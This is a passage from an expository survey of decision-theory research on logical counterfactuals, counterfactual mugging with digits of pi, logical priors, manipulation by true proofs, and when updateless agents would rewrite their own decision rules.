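A commenter questioned whether C(Y | X) was the right starting point and preferred a counterfactual conditional probability, a number for how strongly one would expect Y if X were true, even if that required the world to be different from how it is. This avoids having to pick a single nearest world in which X holds. Demski had been leaning the same way. The main difference he saw was that C(Y | X) is a sentence, which can be part of longer sentences, while a counterfactual probability is only a number.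 Because a logical inductor's market trades shares in sentences, numbers of this sort would need a new kind of contract.

It would be convenient if the probability of the sentence always equalled the number. Robert Stalnaker once proposed the analogous rule for ordinary conditionals, that the probability of "if X, then Y" is P(Y | X). Demski gave the argument that sinks it. Split the probability of the conditional into the cases where Y is true and where it is false, and apply the rule within each:

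P(Y | X) = P(Y | X and Y) × P(Y) + P(Y | X and not Y) × P(not Y) = 1 × P(Y) + 0 × P(not Y) = P(Y).

Every Y would then be independent of every X, so clouds would not be evidence of rain. Nobody in the exchange offered a similar refutation for counterfactuals, but Demski admitted that his hope of equating the two was "possibly deranged".

### Changing the code instead of the logic

A year earlier, Jessica Taylor had argued for dropping logical counterfactuals. Her example is a robot that learns its own source code, takes action X, and later confirms by simulation that this code always returns X. To say that it could have taken Y, the robot has to describe a world in which the same code returns something else. Reasoning about such a world eventually leads to a contradiction, and Taylor doubted that any satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals was possible.

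One of Taylor's alternatives is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened, only an agent that doesn't yet know what it will do. While the agent is uncertain, it can use material conditionals to find out what each action guarantees. Once it knows its action, or for a better-informed observer, the conditionals about the untaken actions are vacuous, so two agents may disagree about whether a third chose well. When choosing between the two banknotes, a nonrealist agent takes the ten if it proves what the ten yields before it becomes sure of its own action. If it first becomes sure that it will take the five, it can be misled by a spurious proof. Taylor accepted that the agent would probably need some form of the chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge would then be a problem.

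By 2020 she preferred policy-dependent source code. On this view, if the robot had taken Y on seeing this code, it would have been a different robot with different code, and would have seen that code instead. The supposition changes which program the robot runs without changing any logical facts. In the five-and-ten case, an agent that supposes it takes the ten is supposing that it runs some program that returns 10. The proof that its actual program returns 5 doesn't contradict this, so the agent can value the ten at ten dollars without a chicken rule.

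Imagining a different program also means imagining a different past, since somebody must have written that program. Demski thought this could mislead an agent badly. For example, an agent might have chosen between two paths for years and learned that the left one always yields 10 and the right one 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine being a program that goes right despite all that experience. Such programs may come mostly from strange worlds. If the right path yields 100 in a tenth of those worlds and 5 in the rest, the agent calculates an expected value of 14.5 and goes right, even though it has learned that the left path is better.

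Taylor replied that the rival view is stranger still, because it requires a program that always picks the best option to pick the worse one. She thought it more natural to suppose that the agent wasn't that kind of program. Demski found her idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail on his example. The difficulty resembles that of the agent that would take the best action only if a cosmic ray had struck it. In both cases the agent judges an action by the kind of world in which it would take that action. Taylor said that the theory was not worked out and claimed only that it had better prospects than a theory of incoherent worlds.

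### Learning from rewards alone

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the dispute by never assigning a payoff to an option that the agent doesn't take. For each decision in a sequence, their agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each pairing a recommended option with a promised reward.

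The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and the hypothesis must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

The agent may therefore ignore an attractive promise only if it has tried the advice and found it wanting.

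Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent from an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. So that poor hypotheses can keep bidding, the agent also pays out an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) to the ith hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the average paid out per round approaches zero.

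One of their theorems settles the case of the two banknotes, which they don't discuss. If an option always gives at least a certain reward when the agent takes it, and the agent can easily identify the option and the amount, then the agent's average reward will in the long run be at least that amount. If the five counts as 0.5 and the ten as 1, the hypothesis "take the ten and expect 1" is correct every time the agent follows it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. In the long run, the share of occasions on which the agent doesn't take the ten goes to zero.

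Garrabrant's rich trader has no counterpart here. A hypothesis that predicts no reward from taking the ten loses the auction, and it can't stop one that predicts more from winning and having its recommendation tried.

But the wait can be long. Suppose the agent has settled on the five, and the correct hypothesis has no income except the allowance above. Its wealth passes 0.5 after 51 rounds if it is third on the list, and after about 3 × 10^21 rounds if it is tenth. It then wins, collects 1, and can bid the full amount from the next round on.

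The approach also handles a problem in which knowing the payoffs leads to a contradiction. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. No agent can know both payoffs and always take the better one, because the second option is better exactly when the agent chooses the first. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues gets 0 whenever it tries the second option and learns to take the first. It may be true that the second option would have paid 1, but the agent's learning does not depend on this.

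Many theories of learning would count that missed reward of 1 as regret and ask the agent to keep its average regret low. Oesterheld and colleagues object with a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75 and one that always takes the second gets 0.25. The first agent has a regret of 0.25, because the second option would have given it 1, while the second agent has no regret, because either option would have given it 0.25. Minimizing regret therefore leads to the smaller reward. Their own agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as evidential decision theory recommends.

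It also crosses the bridge in the version where the troll checks only whether PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, every crossing earns the full reward, so the same theorem applies. A hypothesis that has found the Löbian proof will promise little for crossing, and one that accurately promises more will outbid it. This doesn't explain what is wrong with the proof. Demski had similarly argued that trial-and-error learners in general may handle such problems without showing how to reason about them correctly.

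The guarantees hold only in the limit. The agent has to keep testing bad advice, though less and less often, so it needs a world where no single mistake is fatal. Since no finite number of mistakes violates either condition, an agent that chooses between the two banknotes only once can take the five and still count as rational.

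## Whether to update on a computed fact, 2009 to 2026

The difficulties so far mostly came from one settled fact, the output of the agent's own program. An agent that thinks for long enough will compute other facts too, and must then decide whether to change its plans in response. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best from a fixed prior and follows it regardless of what it later observes. It is much less clear that the agent should keep to that policy when it computes new facts.

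The standard test is counterfactual mugging, which is the wager from the 2013 workshop with a fair coin in place of the digit of pi. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks for money, and an agent that has just seen tails gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, the agent would have committed to paying because that commitment could earn it a larger sum on heads, so an updateless agent pays.

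In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Vladimir Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose the agent hasn't computed the digit. If it is even, the predictor asks for 1,000 dollars. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent 1,000,000 dollars, provided that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. An agent that gives each case a probability of one half values the policy of paying at

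½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500,

and the policy of refusing at nothing. Then it computes the digit and finds that it is even. Paying now costs 1,000 dollars, and no possible world ever offered the million, because pi has the same digits in all of them.

### What the predictor has to work out

The agent seems able to avoid the dilemma by computing the digit and paying only if it is odd. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its 1,000 dollars. If the digit is odd, the predictor simulates the agent, the simulated agent computes that the digit is odd and pays, and the real agent gets the million. If even and odd are given equal prior probability, this policy has an expected value of 500,000 dollars, slightly more than always paying.

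Nesov's predictor alters the agent's code to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. Where the program tests whether the digit is odd, the predictor inserts the answer "no" and runs the rest. The agent that pays only when the digit is odd then refuses, so it doesn't get the million.

| The agent's program | Value if the predictor runs it unchanged | Value if the predictor alters the test |
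|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 499,500 | 499,500 |
| Never pays | 0 | 0 |
| Computes the digit and pays only if it is odd | 500,000 | 0 |

So the agent has a reason to ignore its own calculation only if the predictor tampers with the test. Such a predictor is hard to specify, because the test may not be a separate piece of the program. One commenter asked Nesov what the predictor should do if the question were about the number 1 instead of a digit of pi, and concluded that "what you would do if 1 were even" has no objective answer. The predictor's answer would then depend on the details of its code, and an agent that knew them would rewrite itself until the predictor reached the profitable answer. Nesov thought the two cases differed in degree. A remote digit of pi affects little else that the agent knows, so one can replace it cleanly, whereas the oddness of 1 affects all of arithmetic.

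In a comment on Slepnev's 2012 post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, jacobt raised a related objection. If the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find that it is odd, so there seems to be no answer to whether the agent would pay after verifying that the digit is even. The predictor could ask what the agent would do if its verification malfunctioned, but then the agent has to doubt its own mind.

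Some defenders of paying accept that. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016), Demski recalls Garrabrant's argument that an agent that has just computed "even" can't tell whether it is the real agent or a copy inside the predictor. If it is the copy, its calculation is no evidence about the digit, and paying earns the real agent the million. On this view, the agent only has to allow that someone may have interfered with its arithmetic, and needn't care about worlds with a different pi. Demski wonders how far the argument depends on the details of the predictor's computation. It seems to depend on them entirely, since a predictor that runs the agent unchanged gives the copy no false results.

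Slepnev was briefly enthusiastic about another predictor, which would compare the shortest proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay", and accept the statement with the shorter proof. A reader asked why an agent should lose a million because its digit happened to have a short proof. Eisenstat's counterexamples later refuted essentially the same rule for an agent's own actions, so a predictor that uses it may misjudge agents too.

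### Why a weak agent wants a strong one to pay

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) raises the same dilemma without a contrived predictor. An agent that wants only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd, which is why it controls a universe that can yield either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could yield either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples.

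The staple agent now asks for control, because the paperclip agent would have agreed to swap before it knew the digit. With a prior probability of ½ for each outcome, swapping gives an expected ½ × 10^20 paperclips, while keeping control gives ½ × 10^10. If the paperclip agent had heard of the arrangement while it was still too weak to compute the digit, it would apparently have benefited from becoming an agent that hands over control.

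Slepnev's 2012 post explains why a weak agent wants any cleverer agent it builds to pay the mugger. The weak agent gets the proceeds and cares only whether the new agent pays when asked. Building one that pays is therefore the same as accepting a bet that wins 1,000,000 if the digit is odd and loses 1,000 if it is even, and an agent unsure of the digit accepts this bet.

With these stakes, an agent that is 99.8% sure that the digit is even still writes a program that pays. An agent that expects its future self to refuse has the same reason to replace that self. Slepnev found the conclusion startling. The agent would have to carry a logical prior from the start, never revise it, and keep making sacrifices for worlds whose arithmetic it knows to be false.

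One commenter thought the comparison with a coin failed here. In the usual updateless picture, the agent learns from an observation where it is within a fixed collection of worlds, and the other worlds still exist and can benefit from its policy. But the agent can learn from a calculation which worlds the collection contains. Once the digit turns out to be even, the world that was to receive the million does not exist. The commenter was inclined to say that the agent shouldn't pay, but had no theory that gave this answer.

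### Mixing theories that may be inconsistent

The 2013 workshop tried to construct the unchanging prior. Its random-proof measure valued an action by the share of random proofs that lead to each payoff. Because the measure worked within PA, it gave a false digit no weight. To fix this, Slepnev proposed in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* to draw the proofs from several theories, each with a weight. For the mugging, one theory could be PA plus "the digit is even" and another PA plus "the digit is odd", each with a weight of one half. One of the two is inconsistent, but refuting it requires computing the digit, and random proofs long enough to do that are extremely rare.

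This makes the agent pay, but it also leads the agent to accept losing bets it could have avoided. Suppose a plain bet wins 20 if the digit is odd and loses 10 if it is even. The expected value of accepting is ½ × 20 − ½ × 10 = 5, so the agent accepts, although it could have computed the digit first and declined if it was even. An agent that always treats the digit as uncertain never sees a reason to compute it.

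Slepnev solved this with an idea from Wei Dai. The agent doesn't choose an action directly but a program B, which it then runs and whose output it returns. Let wᵢ be the weight of theory Tᵢ, and let Wᵢ(B, u) be the chance that a random valid proof in Tᵢ shows that the payoff is u if the agent runs B. Then

P(U() = u | the agent runs B) = Σ wᵢ Wᵢ(B, u) / Σ wᵢ Wᵢ(B, v),

where the upper sum covers all theories, and the lower one covers all theories and all payoffs v. The agent looks for the B with the highest expected payoff. Slepnev called the algorithm UDT1.5, so as not to spend a whole version number on something that might turn out to be wrong.

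In the plain bet, one program the agent can run is "compute the digit and accept only if it is odd". T₂ proves that this program wins 20, and the proof is short because the extra axiom gives the result of the calculation. According to T₁, the program declines and gets 0. The program's expected payoff is 10, more than the 5 for accepting without computing the digit, so the agent runs it. The calculation comes out even, so the program declines the bet and the agent keeps its money.

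Against a mugger that alters the test, the corresponding program is worth nothing and "always pay" is worth 499,500, so the agent pays. Under the same rule, the agent looks up the digit when knowing it helps and ignores it when ignorance earns more, without anyone having to label the two problems in advance.

Slepnev claimed success only for "a suitable prior", and the condition is stricter than it may seem. The formula pools the proofs from all the theories, so a theory with shorter proofs about B gets more than its assigned weight. The proof that paying earns a million has to trace what the predictor does, and may well be longer than the proof that paying costs 1,000. If the first proof is 10 bits longer, it has 1/1,024 of the weight of the second. Paying is then worth

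(1,000,000 − 1,024 × 1,000) / 1,025 ≈ −23,

and the agent refuses. One could avoid this by computing the expected payoff within each theory first and then averaging with the fixed weights.

### What a logically ignorant prior should do

In a 2016 post, Demski starts from the same puzzle and considers what the prior should look like. The prior has to give some probability to false mathematical statements, but it can't give one half to every statement, since the agent needs sensible conditional probabilities. Demski therefore requires it to respect "and", "or" and "not", and adds a condition on how it responds to proofs.

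A reasoner that hasn't thought about digits may give the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" probabilities that add up to 3. Once it learns that PA proves that exactly one of them is true, the probabilities should add up to 1. Demski says that a prior has a naturalistic logical update if conditioning on the existence of such a proof always makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a requirement on the prior's conditional probabilities, so a prior can meet it before the reasoner learns whether the proof exists.

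Under Demski's condition, the source of the information makes no difference. If the agent knows that another computer uses the same logic, a theorem from that computer should count as much as one from the agent's own search. Paul Christiano had found that a natural way of handling logical uncertainty violated this principle.

Slepnev was suspicious of conditioning on "X is provable" when one could condition on X itself. Demski answered that the agent has to approve of its updating rule from its original point of view. At that point it doesn't automatically trust what its future self will prove, so it would delete a rule that treated those proofs as truths. But it has opinions about what follows if a proof exists, and conditioning on the proof's existence is an ordinary update that it can endorse in advance.

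He also showed that such a prior exists and that a program can compute it. Like Garrabrant's 2015 procedure, the construction draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept, but its consistency test is much weaker. The test covers only "and", "or", "not" and "provable", under the rule that whatever PA proves is true, and a program can always decide whether a sentence passes. The random theory may contain "2 + 2 = 5" as long as it doesn't include the claim that PA proves otherwise.

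This is attractive for an updateless agent because its fixed prior already includes the updates. If no predictor connects the case where PA proves the digit even with the case where PA proves it odd, the best policy from the original prior is to act in each case as an ordinary agent would after learning the proof. The agent should act differently only where something connects the cases, as the mugger does. Demski hoped such a prior would work this way but had not proved it, and he had not shown that the probabilities settle down as more proofs come in.

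### Manipulation by true proofs

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski proved that for any computable prior with naturalistic logical updates, someone can present valid proofs in an order that prevents the logical probabilities from converging. For a wide variety of sentences, the presenter can push the probability up or down as far as they like at any time.

A simplified case shows how true information can do this. Let A be an open question with probability one half. Let B be a theorem that the agent hasn't recognized, also with probability one half and independent of A. The presenter shows a proof of "A implies B". This excludes the case where A is true and B false, which had a probability of ¼, so the probability of A becomes

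¼ / ¾ = ⅓.

A second theorem of this sort lowers the probability of A to 1/5, and ten of them lower it to 1/1,025. Since B is a theorem, "not A implies B" is also provable, and if the presenter had shown that first, the probability of A would have risen to ⅔. The presenter never lies, and the agent always applies Bayes' rule correctly. The presenter also never runs out of theorems to show, because no computable assignment of probabilities recognizes every theorem.

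Demski's *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* describes the problem this creates for an updateless agent. Methods of revising logical beliefs that converge well don't work by conditioning. An agent that plans ahead and notices this will tend to replace such a method with conditioning, because it expects any other response to new information to lose money on average. But conditioning leaves it open to manipulation. People outside can easily see the danger, but the agent can't, because its prior gives practically no probability to meeting a presenter so lucky in choosing proofs.

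Demski normally accepts an updateless agent's judgement of what is good for it, but he was reluctant to here. He considered whether rational agents should have beliefs about expressive logics like PA at all, though he didn't endorse giving up such beliefs. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he took back part of his proposal, calling GLS, the provability logic behind his consistency test, highly questionable as a model of limited reasoning.

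*An Untrollable Mathematician* gives a later construction that does better, because its probabilities become fully coherent in the limit if the environment eventually asserts every logical truth, whatever else it asserts on the way. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) noticed a remaining weakness, which is that a sentence's weight in the prior limits how far anyone can swing that sentence's probability. Since the weights add up to 1, at most a thousand sentences can have a weight of 0.001 or more. A presenter can still swing the probabilities of all the others between 0.001 and 0.999 before they settle. This is tolerable for an agent with only a few important questions, but bad for one that has to act on many.

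### A secret that the agent cannot forget

The prices in a logical inductor, a market of traders betting on mathematical statements, converge regardless of the order in which proofs arrive. But the later prices do not follow from the early ones by conditioning, so an agent that uses them has no suitable prior to return to. This is the second of the two obstacles that Garrabrant described in 2017.

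In his example, the agent knows the value of a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor doesn't know the value, but it is otherwise far more powerful than the agent and can foresee even the agent's explorations. The agent again takes a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. If the bit is 1 and the predictor expects the agent to take the five whenever the bit is 0, the agent also gets a large reward, say 100 dollars.

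The best policy is to take the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when it is 1. This yields 5 in the first case and 110 in the second, or 57.50 on average. The inductor-based agent instead learns to take the ten almost always and gets about 10. When the bit is 0, no extra reward is available, so the agent does better with the ten. When the bit is 1, its choice doesn't affect the prediction of what it would have done with a 0, so it takes the ten again.

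Garrabrant admitted that the set-up looks contrived but said that the situation is common. People with no secret may still refuse to answer questions, despite the social drawbacks, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one. Much of poker works like this. He was more worried about stability. Before the agent knows the bit, it can foresee that it will take the ten either way, and it would pay to have its decision rule replaced. An ordinary Bayesian agent could choose a policy using its prior over the bit. Garrabrant knew of no way to do the same for facts that an agent learns by computing, and an earlier attempt to build an inductor with a usable prior had not worked for this purpose.

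### How long to keep paying

Even with a usable prior, it isn't clear that an agent should always act on that prior. Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) imagines a mugger who comes back every week and always uses the same coin toss, or the same digit of pi. Each week the agent pays $100, and it would have received $10,000 if the result had been different. Judged by the prior, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first. Demski expects many people who approve of the first payment to feel foolish by the hundredth.

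His more serious argument concerns learning. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to update like an ordinary agent. If the rewards are large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse every mugger to earn them. No evidence against the lizards can change this, because the agent evaluates policies using only the prior. An agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world needs a broad prior, which probably includes many such lizards.

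A commenter replied that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, since they may believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski thought the updateless agent was worse off. Evidence can lower a Bayesian's probability for the god, and people can correct a Bayesian's estimates with feedback, but neither helps an agent that acts on its original probabilities.

As a remedy he considers a condition he calls eventual learning. The agent acts on a prior that lags behind its knowledge but absorbs every fact in the end. It would pay the weekly mugger for a while and then stop. Demski doesn't insist that this is a true requirement of rationality, and he has a second idea, in which the agent's hypotheses bargain with each other instead of being averaged. Suppose the mugger will come five times and the agent starts with 500 dollars. One standard bargaining solution maximizes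 the product of what the two parties end up with:

| Times the agent pays | Wealth if the digit is odd | Wealth if the digit is even | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas an agent that averages the two outcomes pays all five times. Demski concedes that the paying party gets nothing from this bargain and has no reason to enter it. He can only suggest that the payments are part of a larger deal in which each side sometimes benefits.

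The obvious objection is that an agent that expects to stop paying has an incentive to modify itself so that it keeps paying. Demski replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that updateless agents have no incentive to modify themselves. An agent with a broad and foolish prior might well want to change its own rule out of ignorance. Another reader thought that any compromise between updating and not updating only divides up the loss, because for each digit the agent either updates and gives up what a predictor would have paid it for not updating, or doesn't update and gives up what it could have learned.

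### Rules that an agent would not change

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) supplies some of the missing proofs. It examines when an agent that could rewrite itself would not want to.

The easiest case is an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Suppose the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behavior and not on how it reaches its decisions. Rewriting itself to press a button later is then worth exactly as much as planning to press it, so no policy that involves rewriting can beat the best one that doesn't. The proof takes a few lines, but it covers only an agent that settles every future decision in advance. Real agents have to trust future decisions they can't yet predict, and Demski and colleagues don't find the proof satisfying.

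An agent that chooses one action at a time, from the same fixed prior, is more realistic but less stable. Suppose it presses a red or a green button in each of two rounds, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green twice, 5 dollars for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability p to pressing green in the other round, pressing green has an expected value of 10p dollars and pressing red 5(1 − p). When p is below one third, it presses red, and it would prefer to become an agent that plans both rounds together.

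Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind does not want to rewrite itself if such coordination failures are excluded, each self-modification can fix only one later action, and a strong assumption about foresight holds. Roughly, the agent must value its future best choice as highly as if it already knew which choice that was. They compare this to a chess player knowing how good their next move will be before finding it. An agent that still has calculations to do usually lacks such knowledge, so the theorem doesn't apply to the agent with the digit of pi.

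The fairness assumption is also open to doubt. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post asked whether a human who programs a machine to take some action is in the same position as the machine deciding on that action a thousand years later. The human's choice may correlate with the choices of other humans, and the machine's choice with those of other machines. If so, the two decisions can differ in value even though they produce the same outward behaviour. Demski accepted that his approach needs an assumption to exclude this.

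For computed facts, *Understanding Trust* has conjectures instead of theorems. The first difficulty is that the early beliefs of a logical inductor can be almost anything, so acting on them forever would be reckless. Demski and colleagues look for guidance in a mugging with an ordinary coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. The mugger takes 10 dollars on heads and gives 100 on tails, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. Suppose all ten of them land heads. The probability of another head is now 11/12, and paying is worth

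−10 × 11/12 + 100 × 1/12 ≈ −0.83.

Whether the agent should refuse depends on what the mugger does after tails. If the mugger asks how the agent would have acted after these same ten tosses, the agent should use what it learned from them and refuse. If the mugger averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. A sensible updateless agent behaves as if it had updated, unless someone else's reasoning about it gives it a reason not to. A prior over the results of calculations that led to this behavior would do little harm even if it started out bad.

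Nobody has constructed one, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's whole list of current probabilities as the observation. But a sentence stating this list is much longer than any sentence on it, so a logical inductor has no probability for it yet. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction adds rules for such long sentences, so that the inductor's revisions can be read as ordinary conditioning. The agent would still need sensible beliefs about what follows from its own actions in each of these situations, and Demski and colleagues only conjecture that further rules would provide them.

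### Observations without computations

Other researchers think the agent should be updateless about what it observes but update on what it computes. It would pay when the mugger tosses a coin but refuse when the mugger uses a digit the agent has worked out. It would still cooperate with its copies and take one box in Newcomb's problem.

The main argument for updating on computed facts is that an agent should use what it learns by thinking. A logically updateless agent makes the demands that looked best before it thought about its opponent. Two such agents may commit to incompatible demands and keep to them even after both have worked out that the result is ruinous. Similarly, an agent that was once wrong about a piece of mathematics may follow a bad policy forever, even after finding the error. Compared with these failures, occasionally losing a wager on a digit of pi seems minor.

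Another version goes further and drops the fixed prior. The agent chooses policies, and changes to its own code, using everything it knows at the time, including what it has computed. It then handles the predictors it can foresee. But it may still rewrite itself badly just after it is created, when it knows almost nothing, and nobody can say in general what sort of agent it will become.

It is unclear whether one can draw a line between observing and computing. A reader commenting on Slepnev's 2012 post described a safe that contains an ordinary fact and whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe is then much the same as not knowing the answer. An agent can also read the digit off a calculator. If that counts as an observation, the agent pays the mugger after looking at the display but refuses after doing the sum in its head, although it has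 learned the same thing both times. If it counts as a computation, someone has to say which other instrument readings also count as computations. Defenders of the rule answer that an agent can at least identify the calculations it performs itself, and that this is enough to define the rule.

People also disagree about how rare such wagers are. Hardly anyone will meet a mugger with a table of digits, but negotiations between agents that can simulate each other may have the same structure. In such a negotiation, an agent that updates on whatever it computes may have to give way to one that committed itself before computing anything. The first agent could protect itself by making its own commitments in advance, but it would have to choose them before doing the relevant thinking. It would then be relying on the same untested beliefs that made a permanent logical prior look dangerous.
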